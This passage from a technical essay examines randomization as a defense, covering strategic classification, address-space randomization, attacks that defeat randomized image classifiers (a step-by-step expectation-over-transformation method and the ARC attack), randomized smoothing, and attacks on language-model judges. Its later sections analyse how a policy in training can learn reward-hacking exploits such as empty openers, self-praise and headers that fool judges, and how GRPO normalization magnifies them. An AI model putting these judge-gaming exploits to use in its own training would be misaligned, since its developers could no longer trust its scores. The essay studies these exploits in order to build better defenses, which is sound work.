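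The paper also considers jobs with many tasks, where the employer pays for a random subset. Paying for fewer tasks, like making the two rates more unequal, strengthens the incentive to balance and increases the risk. Paying for a random subset is the model's closest parallel to scoring an answer on a random part of a rubric.

All these comparisons involve contracts that pay a set rate per unit of each task. The authors acknowledge that a more complicated contract with no coin could do better. It would pay the worker, for any performance, the certain amount that the worker values as much as the gamble. In the square-root example, a worker who produces *x* on one task and *y* on the other would receive:

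((√*x* + √*y*)/2)²

This formula pays 0.5 for an even split and 0.25 for putting everything into one task, so even a risk-neutral worker would split the effort evenly, which the coin can't achieve. Ederer and colleagues prefer the coin because formulas like this are hard to describe and hard for workers to understand. That matters less when the worker is a model that only ever receives a score.

### Passing a known classifier

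Randomness can also deter people who don't mind risk, if gaming takes effort or money. Research on strategic classification is about people who know a classifier's rule and spend effort or money changing their features, such as a test score, to get a favorable decision without becoming better qualified.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half the applicants have a score of 2 and are qualified, and the other half have a score of 1 and are not. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's utility, and raising a score from 1 to 2 subtracts 0.5. If the classifier accepts only applicants with a 2, everyone with a 1 raises their score and gets in. Accepting everyone or rejecting everyone is no better, so every fixed rule is right about only half the applicants.

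Now suppose the classifier always accepts a score of 2 and accepts a score of 1 with probability one half. Cheating to raise a 1 to a 2 improves the chance of acceptance by 0.5, which is no more than it costs. The applicants care only about their average payoff, so none of them cheat. The classifier is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the others, for an accuracy of 75 percent.

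A strict cutoff can be accurate and still force qualified people to game it. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the cost to qualified people of changing their features. In another of their examples, scores run from 1 to 100, people with at least 50 are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of the value of acceptance. A cutoff of 52 sorts everyone correctly, because unqualified people would need at least three more points, which would cost them at least as much as acceptance is worth. But qualified people at 50 have to gain two points, and those at 51 have to gain one. If there is one person at each score, their combined cost equals the value of one acceptance.

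A randomized rule could instead accept a 49 one time in three, a 50 two times in three and everyone from 51 up. Nobody would gain by changing a score, and the expected number of mistakes would be two thirds. This rule is less accurate than the cutoff but more efficient. Braverman and Garg prove that, under mild assumptions about costs, a rule can achieve the highest possible efficiency while giving nobody a reason to change their score. Under such a rule, the chance of acceptance never rises faster than the cost of reaching a higher score, so the rule needs probabilities between 0 and 1 unless a small change is very expensive. Their analysis covers only people described by a single feature.

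### The temptation to stop randomizing

In the two-score example, once the coin flip has led all applicants to leave their scores alone, the classifier's owner could reject everyone with a 1 and raise accuracy from 75 to 100 percent. But if applicants expect this, they will go back to raising their scores, and accuracy will fall to 50 percent. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a randomized classifier is more accurate than every fixed one, its owner can do better still by abandoning it after people have responded. The benefit of randomizing therefore depends on the owner being bound to keep doing it.

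Such commitments may be hard to make. The law may require identical decisions for identical applicants. When many institutions choose among the same people, as in college admissions, each one has little influence on how applicants behave and little reason to keep randomizing for the common good.

The employer in the two-task model doesn't have this problem. According to Ederer and colleagues, the result is the same if the employer picks the odds while the worker is choosing how to work. If the employer waits to see the results before choosing which task to pay more for, the worker balances the tasks even more evenly, because the employer is likely to pay more for whichever task the worker neglected.

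As an alternative, Braverman and Garg suggest making the features noisier. Suppose an applicant whose true level is 1 shows up as a 2 half the time, while an applicant at level 2 always shows up as a 2. A fixed rule that accepts every 2 gives the same chances of acceptance as the coin did and is also 75 percent accurate. The owner can't exploit the applicants' honesty because it never sees their true levels. Braverman and Garg argue that limiting what an institution may see is easier than making it ignore what it has seen. They also describe cases where two equally qualified groups differ in how easily they can game the rule, and the right amount of noise makes decisions equally accurate for both.

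### Two classifiers that are hard to game together

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the theory to people with any number of features. The owner publishes a set of classifiers and the odds of using each, then draws one for every decision. People choose the change that maximizes their average score minus its cost, so they too are indifferent to risk. The best randomized scheme can't be less accurate than the best single classifier, because the owner could choose to use that classifier every time. It needs roughly as much training data as a fixed classifier.

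Geary and Gouk give two conditions that they say guarantee an improvement from randomizing. The best single classifier must still make some mistakes after people game it. There must also be two equally good classifiers for which the best way to game one is never the best way to game the other. They expect such pairs when features are redundant. For example, one classifier might judge loan applicants by income and another by repayment history, and faking both would be harder than faking either one.

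The proof assumes that the response people like best is also the worst one for the classifier's owner, which isn't always true. Suppose 90 percent of applicants are qualified, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. One classifier accepts anyone with certificate A, the other accepts anyone with certificate B, and each certificate costs 60 percent of what acceptance is worth. Both of the theorem's conditions hold. With either classifier alone, everyone buys the right certificate and gets in, so the error rate is 10 percent. But if the owner flips a fair coin to choose the classifier, one certificate gives only a 50 percent chance of acceptance, so nobody buys any. The error rate rises to 90 percent, and no other odds bring it below 10 percent. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption that gaming, on balance, hurts accuracy.

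### What a trained model would have to share

Standard training maximizes expected reward, which makes a policy resemble the risk-neutral worker, on whom the coin has no effect. A designer could imitate risk aversion by training on the square root of a graded score. An answer that half satisfies each of two criteria would then score 0.71 whichever criterion the coin selected, while an answer that fully satisfied one and ignored the other would average 0.50. If the judge returns only 0 or 1, taking the square root changes nothing, because both values are their own square roots.

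Committing to randomness is easier in training than in college admissions, since the program draws judges as its code specifies and the policy responds only to the scores it receives. But the designer may still face the temptation that Braverman and Garg describe. If a run with random judges produces few exploits, replacing the pool with its most accurate judge seems to improve judging with no downside. Exploits that the pool had discouraged could then become worth learning.

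The hardest assumption to satisfy may be that gaming requires giving something up. A student who wants a higher test score spends time and money, but a policy can write a favored phrase as easily as any other text. It loses only the reward it could have earned with different text, which is very little when an empty opener replaces an attempt at a very hard question.

Other exploits displace almost nothing else in an answer. The same answer can include a tidy summary that pleases one judge and a row of headers that pleases another. It then games both judges at once, so Geary and Gouk's second condition fails and choosing between the judges at random offers no protection. A strict length limit would force some tradeoff, because the summary and the headers would compete for space with each other and with the substance of the answer.

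## What has randomization achieved as a defense in computer security and image recognition?

Security engineers have used randomized defenses for more than twenty years, and computer-vision researchers have proposed many since about 2017. Other researchers then attacked these defenses with full knowledge of how they worked, and their results show how much protection remains once an attacker adapts.

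### Moving-target defense

In computer security, the general name for this approach is moving-target defense. The defender keeps changing some feature of a system so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. That feature might be the network addresses or configuration of a company's servers, or the location of a program's code in memory. Some researchers have applied the idea to machine learning by changing the model itself.

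The most widely used version is address space layout randomization, which every major operating system includes. Many attacks exploit a bug that lets the attacker make a program jump to a memory address they choose, such as that of a function that opens a command line. If the function is always at the same address, the attacker can look it up in another copy of the program. With a randomized layout, the address changes when the program restarts, so the attacker has to find it again, and a jump to the wrong address usually crashes the program.

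How well this works depends on how many positions are possible and how the attacker can search them. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server on a 32-bit Linux machine whose layout had 65,536 possible positions. Each wrong guess crashed one of the server's worker processes, but the server replaced it with one that had the same layout, so the attackers could rule out positions one at a time. They broke in after 216 seconds on average.

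Drawing a new layout after every crash would only roughly double the average number of guesses an attacker needs. If the layout stays fixed, an attacker who tries *N* positions in order needs about *N*/2 guesses on average. If it changes after each guess, the average is *N*. Increasing *N* helps more, and 64-bit machines have room for far more positions.

Frequent changes matter more when the attacker has to gather information before attacking. Suppose it takes six hours to scan a network for a weak server and another two to break into it. If the addresses change once a week, the attacker has up to 162 hours left to break in after the scan. If they change every four hours, each scan is out of date before it ends. A moving target hinders the attacker only if it moves faster than the attacker can learn, and each move also creates work for the defender, because legitimate users still have to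 find the servers.

Even fast changes don't help against an attack that never relied on the changing feature. A stolen password works whatever the server's address is. A bug that reveals one memory address can also defeat address randomization, because the randomization usually shifts a whole block of code together, so an attacker can work out the other addresses from that one.

A major advantage of address randomization is that a jump address that is right for one memory layout is wrong for nearly all the others, so no single address works fairly well on average. The randomized image classifiers of the late 2010s lacked this advantage.

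### Attacking the average transformation

To make an image classifier mislabel a picture, an attacker typically changes each pixel by no more than about 8 of 256 brightness levels, which is too little for people to notice. The classifier is usually a neural network, and the attacker finds these changes by computing its gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would raise or lower the score for a given label. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that favors a wrong label, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

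In 2018, Xie and colleagues added a random step before an image classifier. It rescaled each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a black frame 331 pixels wide, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. They tested the defense with images altered to fool the classifier under a small, fixed set of these combinations. The classifier still correctly labeled 32.8 percent of the images it had labeled correctly before the attack. The researchers considered a stronger attack, over many more of the combinations, computationally impossible.

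Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, carried out that attack. They assumed that the attacker has a copy of the network and knows the odds of each transformation but can't see which one the defender will draw. Their method, expectation over transformation, works like this:

1. Start with the original image and choose a wrong label to aim for.
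2. Draw several random transformations, perhaps ten, and apply each to the current image.
3. For each transformed copy, compute how a small change in the original pixels would affect the score for the wrong label.
4. Average these gradients and move the pixels a little in the direction of the average.
5. If a pixel has moved further than the limit allows, pull it back.
6. Repeat with newly drawn transformations until the wrong label wins on nearly every draw.

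The attack relies on a simple identity. Write *t* for a random transformation, *x* for the image, *f* for the classifier's score and ∇ for the gradient. Then:

∇ E<sub>*t*</sub>[*f*(*t*(*x*))] = E<sub>*t*</sub>[∇*f*(*t*(*x*))]

The gradient of the average score equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker never has to work through all 12,528 combinations. The gradients from a few randomly drawn combinations give a noisy estimate that is correct on average, and much of the noise cancels over many steps.

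Athalye and his coauthors cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero. They counted an altered image as a success only if the classifier got it wrong on all ten random draws, and they could still make it return whatever wrong label they chose. Xie's team had fitted its altered images to a few sizes and positions, and many of them failed at others. Fresh draws at every step favor alterations that work across all the transformations. A policy that trains against randomly drawn judges also gets fresh draws at every step.

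Two other randomized defenses failed in a similar way. Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of the network's neurons at random each time it reads an image. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took one step, using the gradient from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step and reduced accuracy to zero. Guo and colleagues had discarded random pixels and filled them in again, or rebuilt the image from patches of clean pictures. They reported accuracy above 60 percent under attack for their best versions and attributed this largely to the attacker not knowing the random choices. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to zero as well by averaging over draws and approximating the gradient for steps that have no exact one.

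These were among nine defenses that one machine-learning conference accepted in 2018. Seven of the nine depended on making the gradient hard to use, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially. The two whose claims survived used adversarial training on altered images, and neither used randomness when classifying an image.

Expectation over transformation takes longer than an ordinary attack because each step needs several gradients. Athalye and colleagues argue that a classifier that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second, if attacks succeed equally often on both. The extra time does matter in moving-target defense, because the attacker's information expires. The image transformations, however, are always drawn with the same probabilities, so an attacker with a copy of the classifier can take as long as necessary.

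### When noise only slows the attack

Later designers used many more transformations. In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms, which puts each image through a random series of changes such as blurring, added noise and JPEG compression. They reported that it was 24 times as accurate under attack as earlier defenses.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt the barrage and tested it on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories. Without an attack, the defended classifier labeled 88.1 percent of the photographs correctly. An attack that approximated the transformations' gradients with small neural networks, as the original evaluation had done, reduced accuracy to 52.3 percent. An attack that used exact gradients wherever they exist reduced it to 25.2 percent, so much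 of the apparent protection had come from the attacker's poor approximations.

They then tried to build the strongest defense of this type they could. They chose from 33 kinds of transformation, used an automatic search to tune the strength and frequency of each, and averaged the network's output over several random draws for every prediction. These are the accuracies under different attacks, with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, as a second test:

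| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Expectation over transformation | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| The new attack by Sitawarin and colleagues | 6.3% | 29.9% |

AutoAttack did badly because it usually stops as soon as an image fools the classifier once. Against a randomized defense, that one success may be luck, and the same image may fail on the next draw.

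The new attack still targets the average over transformations, but it handles noise in the gradient better. It averages the network's raw scores over the draws before computing the error, relies more on the parts of the gradient that agree from one draw to the next, and builds up momentum over many steps. Momentum alone reduced accuracy on Imagenette to 23 percent, and the other changes without momentum reduced it to 51 percent. The random transformations had mostly slowed the attack on Imagenette. Even the improved version needed more than a thousand steps before its results leveled off, so a shorter test could easily make the defense look robust.

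Adversarial training without randomness kept accuracy at 37.1 percent on Imagenette and 45.3 percent on CIFAR-10, well above the random defense on both. Combining the two methods raised the random defense's accuracy to 41.3 percent on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7 percent on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to the attack used during training, which they had to limit to 50 steps per image, too few to produce alterations useful for training.

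### Drawing one classifier from several

Random transformations all feed the same network, so they may leave its weaknesses largely in place. Choosing randomly among different networks should vary the weaknesses more. Pinot and colleagues proved that some mixture of two classifiers does better than any single one, and they also built a two-classifier mixture. They used adversarial training for the first classifier and trained the second on images altered to fool the first. On CIFAR-10, they reported 55 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 42 percent for adversarial training alone.

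This gain disappeared under a better attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* repeated the experiment with a small network called ResNet-20. A single adversarially trained classifier correctly classified 45.7 percent of altered images. The mixture, which used that classifier about nine times in ten, scored 61.1 percent under the usual attack but 40.7 percent under a new one called ARC. Across five network designs and two ways of limiting the alteration, ARC always left the mixture less accurate than the single classifier.

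The usual attack follows the gradient of the average loss, a measure of how wrong the classifiers' scores are. The same kind of averaging defeated random resizing, but here it can overlook an attack that works. Suppose one classifier fails if the attacker moves an image 0.9 units east, the other fails if it moves 0.9 units north, and the limit is one unit in any direction. If both classifiers contribute equally to the average gradient, it points northeast. Moving one unit northeast covers only about 0.71 units in each direction, which fools neither classifier. Moving one unit due east fools the first classifier and so succeeds on half the draws.

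For each classifier in turn, ARC estimates the smallest change to the input that would fool it, adds that to the changes made so far, and keeps the result only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. The older attack didn't improve when the researchers gave it ten random starting points. Accuracy under attack rose slightly, to 63 percent, because the extra starting points made the attack better at maximizing average loss, which is different from fooling the classifiers as often as possible.

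Another test used three classifiers that a different team had trained to have different weaknesses. Each labeled about 87 percent of images correctly when the attack was aimed at one of the others, but failed completely when the attack was aimed at itself. If no alteration could fool two of them at once, choosing among the three with equal odds would keep accuracy near 67 percent. The older attack reduced accuracy to 43.4 percent and ARC reduced it to 14.9 percent, so many images must have had alterations that fooled two or all three classifiers. Attacks aimed at one classifier at a time had rarely found these alterations. A designer who collects exploits against each judge separately and checks that they fail on the other judges could overestimate how diverse the pool is in the same way.

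*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* gives the exact condition under which drawing between two classifiers helps. Let η<sub>1</sub> and η<sub>2</sub> be the shares of images on which an attacker can make each classifier fail. Let D be the share on which the attacker can fool either classifier but no single alteration fools both. A random draw beats the better classifier if and only if:

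D > |η<sub>1</sub> − η<sub>2</sub>|

The defender then does best by choosing each classifier with equal probability, and the expected failure rate under attack is (η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub> − D)/2. If the classifiers fail on 50 and 60 percent of images and D is 30 percent, the mixture fails 40 percent of the time. If D is only 5 percent, the defender does better using the first classifier alone. In the earlier game with judges A and B, the best odds were uneven because those judges accepted each exploit with some probability, whereas a classifier always gives the same output for a given image.

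The condition also explains why the mixture by Pinot and colleagues failed. An attacker could fool its second classifier on every image, so the random draw would have been worthwhile only if D had exceeded about 46 percent. According to the paper, large values of D are hard to achieve in practice because alterations that fool one network tend to fool others.

It then describes a method for training better mixtures. Each new classifier trains on images altered to fool the whole mixture, including the new classifier, so that every member has some resistance to attack. Five ResNet-20 classifiers trained this way reached 47.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of ARC, compared with 42.0 percent for a single classifier. Much of the gain came from having several classifiers, since five trained separately from different random starting points reached 45.8 percent.

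In theory, drawing at random among five classifiers that each fail on 58 percent of attacked images could lower the failure rate to as little as 11.6 percent, but the measured rate was about 53 percent. Drawing among four classifiers did match the accuracy under attack of a method that runs all four on every image and combines their scores, and it used a quarter of the computation per image.

### A guarantee from many noisy copies

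Randomized smoothing has fared better because it comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ.

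Let *p* be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and suppose *p* is above one half. Let Φ be the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> its inverse. Then no alteration smaller than the following radius can change the majority label:

R = σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.64.

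The formula comes from the worst case, in which the boundary between two labels is a flat plane and the attacker moves the image straight toward it. At the start, the image lies Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) standard deviations from the boundary. Moving it a distance *d* uses up *d*/σ of them, so the probability of the original label falls to:

Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − *d*/σ)

In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers the probability from 0.90 to about 0.75, and lowering it to one half takes a move of 0.64. Cohen and his coauthors proved that no other shape of boundary lets the attacker do better.

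The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values. An image 224 pixels wide and high has about 150,000 values, three colors for each pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker changes every value equally, a distance of 0.64 allows a change of only about 0.0017 in each, less than half of one brightness level. An attacker who changes a single value could move it by almost 0.64. These guarantees are modest, but *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* notes that before this line of work, nobody had shown that a provable defense was feasible on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

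The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network, the value of σ and every detail of the procedure. It depends on combining many noisy copies, because the defender has to estimate *p* from samples, and the number of copies limits how large a radius the defender can certify. One copy is too few to certify any radius. If 100 copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9 percent confident only that *p* is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 when σ is 0.5.

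Averaging is not enough, since the defense that Sitawarin and colleagues broke also averaged over several draws. The noise must also be large enough to blur the difference between the original image and the altered one. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, prove that when a network adds a suitable kind of noise, two nearby inputs produce similar distributions of outputs. The attacker's alteration therefore changes the odds of each label only slightly, but any one draw can still be wrong. They distinguish such a network from randomized smoothing, which uses it to build a new classifier. A vote over many draws gives both images the same label, as long as one label has a clear lead.

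Adding noise can reduce protection, because it also makes the image harder to recognize. Doubling σ to 1 would double the radius if *p* stayed at 0.9. If the additional noise lowers *p* to 0.7, the radius instead shrinks to 0.52. Experiments by Pinot, Meunier and their coauthors show a similar tradeoff between accuracy and robustness as the noise increases.

### What could serve as noise for a text judge?

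An AI judge's input is text, and there is no obvious way to add a little bell-curve noise to a sentence. A designer could instead delete random words, have another model paraphrase the answer, or change how the software divides the text into tokens. Each method would produce many versions of one answer, and the judge's verdicts on them would be counted as votes.

The designer can't prove anything about the vote without a measure of distance under which small changes are harmless. Counting changed words works poorly because inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a good paraphrase can change nearly every word without altering the meaning. A measure based on meaning would suit the task better, but computing it would probably require another language model, which could have weaknesses of its own.

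Random deletion does give a simple guarantee against replaced words. Suppose a reading keeps each word with probability 0.1, and an attacker replaces three words of an answer. With probability 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73 percent, the judge sees none of the replacements and reads exactly what it would have read from the original. The replacements can therefore change the probability of acceptance by at most 27 percentage points. If the judge rejected the original answer on at least 78 percent of readings, it would still reject the altered one on most readings.

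But a judge that sees one word in ten can hardly grade a mathematical proof. If it sees half the words, it has an 87.5 percent chance of seeing at least one of the three replacements, and the guarantee disappears even for an answer that it originally rejected on every reading. The text judge faces the same tradeoff as the image classifier, but more severely.

The guarantee also covers only answers close to some starting text. That would help against an attacker who changes a few words of a bad essay that the judge already rejects. But a policy in training can write anything, and the empty answer "Thought process:" does not have to be close to an answer the judge rejects. Smoothing also stabilizes wrong verdicts, so if a judge wrongly accepts most noisy versions of an answer, the vote makes that mistake more consistent.

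Paraphrasing should disrupt an exploit that depends on exact characters, such as a meaningless string found by automatic search. It would probably leave self-praise or an invented "Key context" section intact, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the content. The paraphrasing model might also correct errors, and the judge would then grade a better answer than the policy wrote.

Tests on language-model judges suggest that disrupting the text has significant drawbacks. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustJudge, a framework for testing attacks and defenses on these judges. One of its eight defenses is retokenization, which breaks words into smaller fragments than the model normally reads. The usual version picks which words to break up at random. The framework does not include paraphrasing or random deletion.

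The researchers compared the defenses on machine translation in six language directions. Each attack altered a deliberately poor translation to raise its score, and counted as successful if the score rose even slightly more than the measured change in quality. The researchers also measured how well defenses that change what the judge reads preserved its ordinary scores, and how many harmless answers got through defenses that block suspicious ones.

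| Defense | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% |
| Retokenization | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Filter for improbable passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Second model that looks for attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Markers around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% |

Retokenization stopped the most attacks but also harmed normal judging the most, evidently because breaking text into fragments disrupted honest text as well as the attacker's.

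The 16.8 percent figure may also understate what a determined attacker could do. Eight of the fifteen attacks in RobustJudge insert fixed text, blank the answer or repeat it, without using any feedback from the judge. An attacker could instead test each candidate against many random tokenizations and keep what worked on average, as Athalye and colleagues did against random resizing.

Li and colleagues also average the two measures, the share of attacks that still succeed and the share of normal judging that the defense destroys. Lower scores are better, and retokenization scores 43.6, the worst of the eight defenses, while the second model scores 30.3, the best. The same formula gives 29.9 for a judge with no defense. Even the best defense is therefore worth using only if a successful attack does more harm than an equal loss of normal judging.

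## What does a model learn when its judge is drawn at random?

Attackers beat many of the randomized image classifiers by averaging over random draws. Training against random judges does much the same averaging automatically.

### One draw and the average of all

Suppose a pool has N judges and the program draws one for each answer with equal odds. Write S<sub>*j*</sub>(*y*) for the score that judge *j* gives answer *y*, and S̄(*y*) for the mean score over the whole pool. Training maximizes the expected score. If the draw doesn't depend on the answer, then:

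E<sub>*y*</sub> E<sub>*j*</sub>[S<sub>*j*</sub>(*y*)] = E<sub>*y*</sub>[S̄(*y*)]

The right-hand side is what training would maximize if every judge scored every answer and the program used the mean. The same is true of each update. In the simplest method, the program makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its score. Writing π for the policy and ∇ for the gradient with respect to its parameters, the expected update is:

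E[S<sub>*j*</sub>(*y*) ∇ log π(*y*)] = E[S̄(*y*) ∇ log π(*y*)]

In expectation, then, the policy learns the same thing from one randomly drawn judge as it would from the average of all the judges. Athalye and colleagues used the same kind of identity to attack random resizing.

The model of a judge's score that Wang and colleagues use, true quality plus bias plus noise, shows what happens to each judge's quirks. Let B<sub>*j*</sub> be the bias of judge *j* and B̄ the mean bias of the pool. The score from a random judge is:

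true quality + B̄ + (B<sub>*j*</sub> − B̄) + noise

The term in parentheses averages to zero over draws, so it behaves like additional noise. Suppose four judges add 0.4, 0.1, 0 and −0.1 to the score of any answer with headers. A policy trained against the first judge alone gains 0.4 from using headers, while one trained against a randomly drawn judge gains 0.1 on average. The gain is also 0.1 if all four judges score every answer and their scores are averaged, so the reduction comes from the variety of judges rather than the random draw. If headers have no downside for the policy, a gain of 0.1 is still enough for it to learn to use them.

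A model can therefore still learn exploits that work on the average judge. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model with no information about who will rate it can't target one annotator's weaknesses, but can still learn forms of gaming that work on average across all annotators, human or AI.

Drawing one judge at random takes fewer judge calls than using the whole pool, but it makes the scores noisier. If a share *p* of the pool accepts an answer, a single pass-or-fail verdict has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the judges all agree and highest when they split evenly.

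### The division in GRPO breaks the equivalence

The argument so far applies when the program trains on raw scores. If it first transforms the scores nonlinearly, such as by taking their square root, drawing one judge at random can give a different result from averaging all the judges. GRPO includes a nonlinear step because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. When every judge scores every answer, the program averages the judges' scores before dividing, whereas when it draws one judge per group, it divides first and the averaging happens over many groups.

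A hypothetical example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose a group has eight answers. One is an exploit that one of four judges accepts, and the other seven are honest failures that every judge rejects.

If all four judges score the group, the exploit gets 0.25 and the other answers get 0. The mean is about 0.031 and the standard deviation about 0.083, so the exploit's advantage is (0.25 − 0.031)/0.083, or 2.65. An answer that all four judges accepted would also have had an advantage of 2.65 in its place. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the score, so a single nonzero score in a group of G answers always has an advantage of √(G − 1), even if only one judge in a hundred accepted the exploit.

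If the program instead draws one judge for the group, the exploit gets an advantage of 2.65 in a quarter of groups. In the rest, every score is zero, so the group has no effect. The mean advantage across all groups is 0.66.

The gap shrinks quickly if some of the other seven answers are correct and every judge accepts them. The table shows the exploit's mean advantage in each case. The last column subtracts the group's mean score without the division.

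| Correct answers among the other seven | All four judges averaged | One judge drawn per group | Either method, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 2 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.16 |

Drawing and averaging therefore differ almost entirely on hard prompts, where the policy rarely produces a correct answer. On these prompts, averaging the pool gives the exploit as large an advantage as training against the flawed judge alone. Drawing keeps a fourfold difference between an answer that one judge accepts and one that all four accept.

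Drawing the judge at random slows the policy's learning of the exploit but doesn't prevent it, because an advantage of 0.66 is still positive and the group contains no better answer to reinforce. The same arithmetic applies to a rare correct answer that three overly strict judges reject, so drawing at random also weakens the signal from that answer.

Researchers have seen division by the standard deviation inflate small differences in practice. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) examines image generation, where a reward model often gives nearly identical scores to all the images in a group. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns trivial gaps into large advantages, and the image model over-optimizes for them. The paper calls this "illusory advantage". Averaging the scores of a pool of judges can create such small gaps, since an answer that pleases only one judge in twenty scores 0.05 above the rest.

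For pass-or-fail scores, there is an exact account of what the division does. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, build on earlier work showing that with large groups, GRPO maximizes a transformed version of the acceptance rate *p* on each prompt:

2 arcsin √*p*

The slope of this curve is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 2 when *p* is 0.5 and about 10 when *p* is 0.01. A rise of one percentage point in the acceptance rate therefore counts about five times as much when the judge accepts 1 percent of answers as when it accepts half. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates. Extremely easy or extremely hard problems supplied 13.9 percent of the training signal without the division and 24.7 percent with it.

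### The same problem with random audits

Dividing by the standard deviation can also work against the designer. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies a related setup, where a check that takes little compute scores every answer and a stronger verifier audits a random few. If the program audits each answer with probability *p*, it divides each correction by *p*, so that a few large corrections replace many small ones. Without the division by the standard deviation, the expected update is the same as if the verifier had audited every answer.

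This is no longer true when the advantage is divided by the group's standard deviation. A large correction to one answer also increases the standard deviation, so that answer's advantage can't fall below a fixed floor (about −2.5 for a group of eight), however large the correction is. The other answers all get nearly the same positive advantage, including any exploits that the verifier didn't audit.

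The paper gives the expected effect for a group with four exploits and four honest failures. Auditing everything would push the policy away from the exploits with a strength of 0.468, and auditing nothing would push it toward them equally strongly. At the paper's audit budget, random audits left a push of 0.016 toward the exploits, so most of the benefit of auditing disappeared.

The solution was to audit whole groups at random. The program computes how much the audit changes each answer's advantage after the division, then scales up that change to account for the groups it skipped. The expected update is then correct again because the averaging happens after the division. Drawing one judge for a whole group also puts the averaging after the division, but in that case the policy learns something different from what it would learn if the scores were averaged first.

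### Leaving out the division

A variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", subtracts the group's mean score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so averaging the judges before or after it gives the same result. In the example with no correct answers, averaging the pool gives the exploit 0.25 − 0.031 = 0.22 every time. Drawing one judge gives it 0.875 in a quarter of groups, which also averages 0.22. A correct answer that all four judges accept would get 0.875, so the fourfold difference returns under both methods.

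Another common method, RLOO, compares each answer with the mean of the others in its group. Bay and Yearick show that this equals Dr. GRPO's calculation up to a constant factor, and conclude that the division is the only one of these steps that changes what training maximizes. Their analysis leaves out GRPO's clipping, which limits how far an update can change an answer's probability. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, but it could make later updates on the same answers differ slightly between drawing one judge at random and averaging the judges' scores.

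*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes an intermediate option that divides by a standard deviation computed over a whole batch of prompts. In a large batch, the judge drawn for one group hardly affects this standard deviation. Drawing a judge at random should then give nearly the same expected update as averaging the judges' scores, apart from a difference in overall scale that adjusting the learning rate can correct.

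Leaving out the division reduces the weight of very hard prompts, including those where a rare success is genuine. In a simulated training run with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved the success rate on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. A designer who drops the division to avoid magnifying rare exploits therefore also gives up some of this progress.

### When judges compare answers

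Drawing a judge at random also gives different results from averaging the judges' scores when judges compare answers in pairs and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that learns to assign scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study comparisons influenced by something missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that the standard method then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. If raters give numerical scores instead, and the reward model is fitted to them by least squares, it learns each answer's mean score.

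These rules can rank an exploit differently. Suppose every judge gives an honest answer 0.5, while one judge in three gives the exploit 1.0 and the other two give it 0.45. The exploit has the higher mean score, 0.63 against 0.50, but it loses two comparisons in three. With only these two answers, a reward model trained on comparisons scores the honest one higher.

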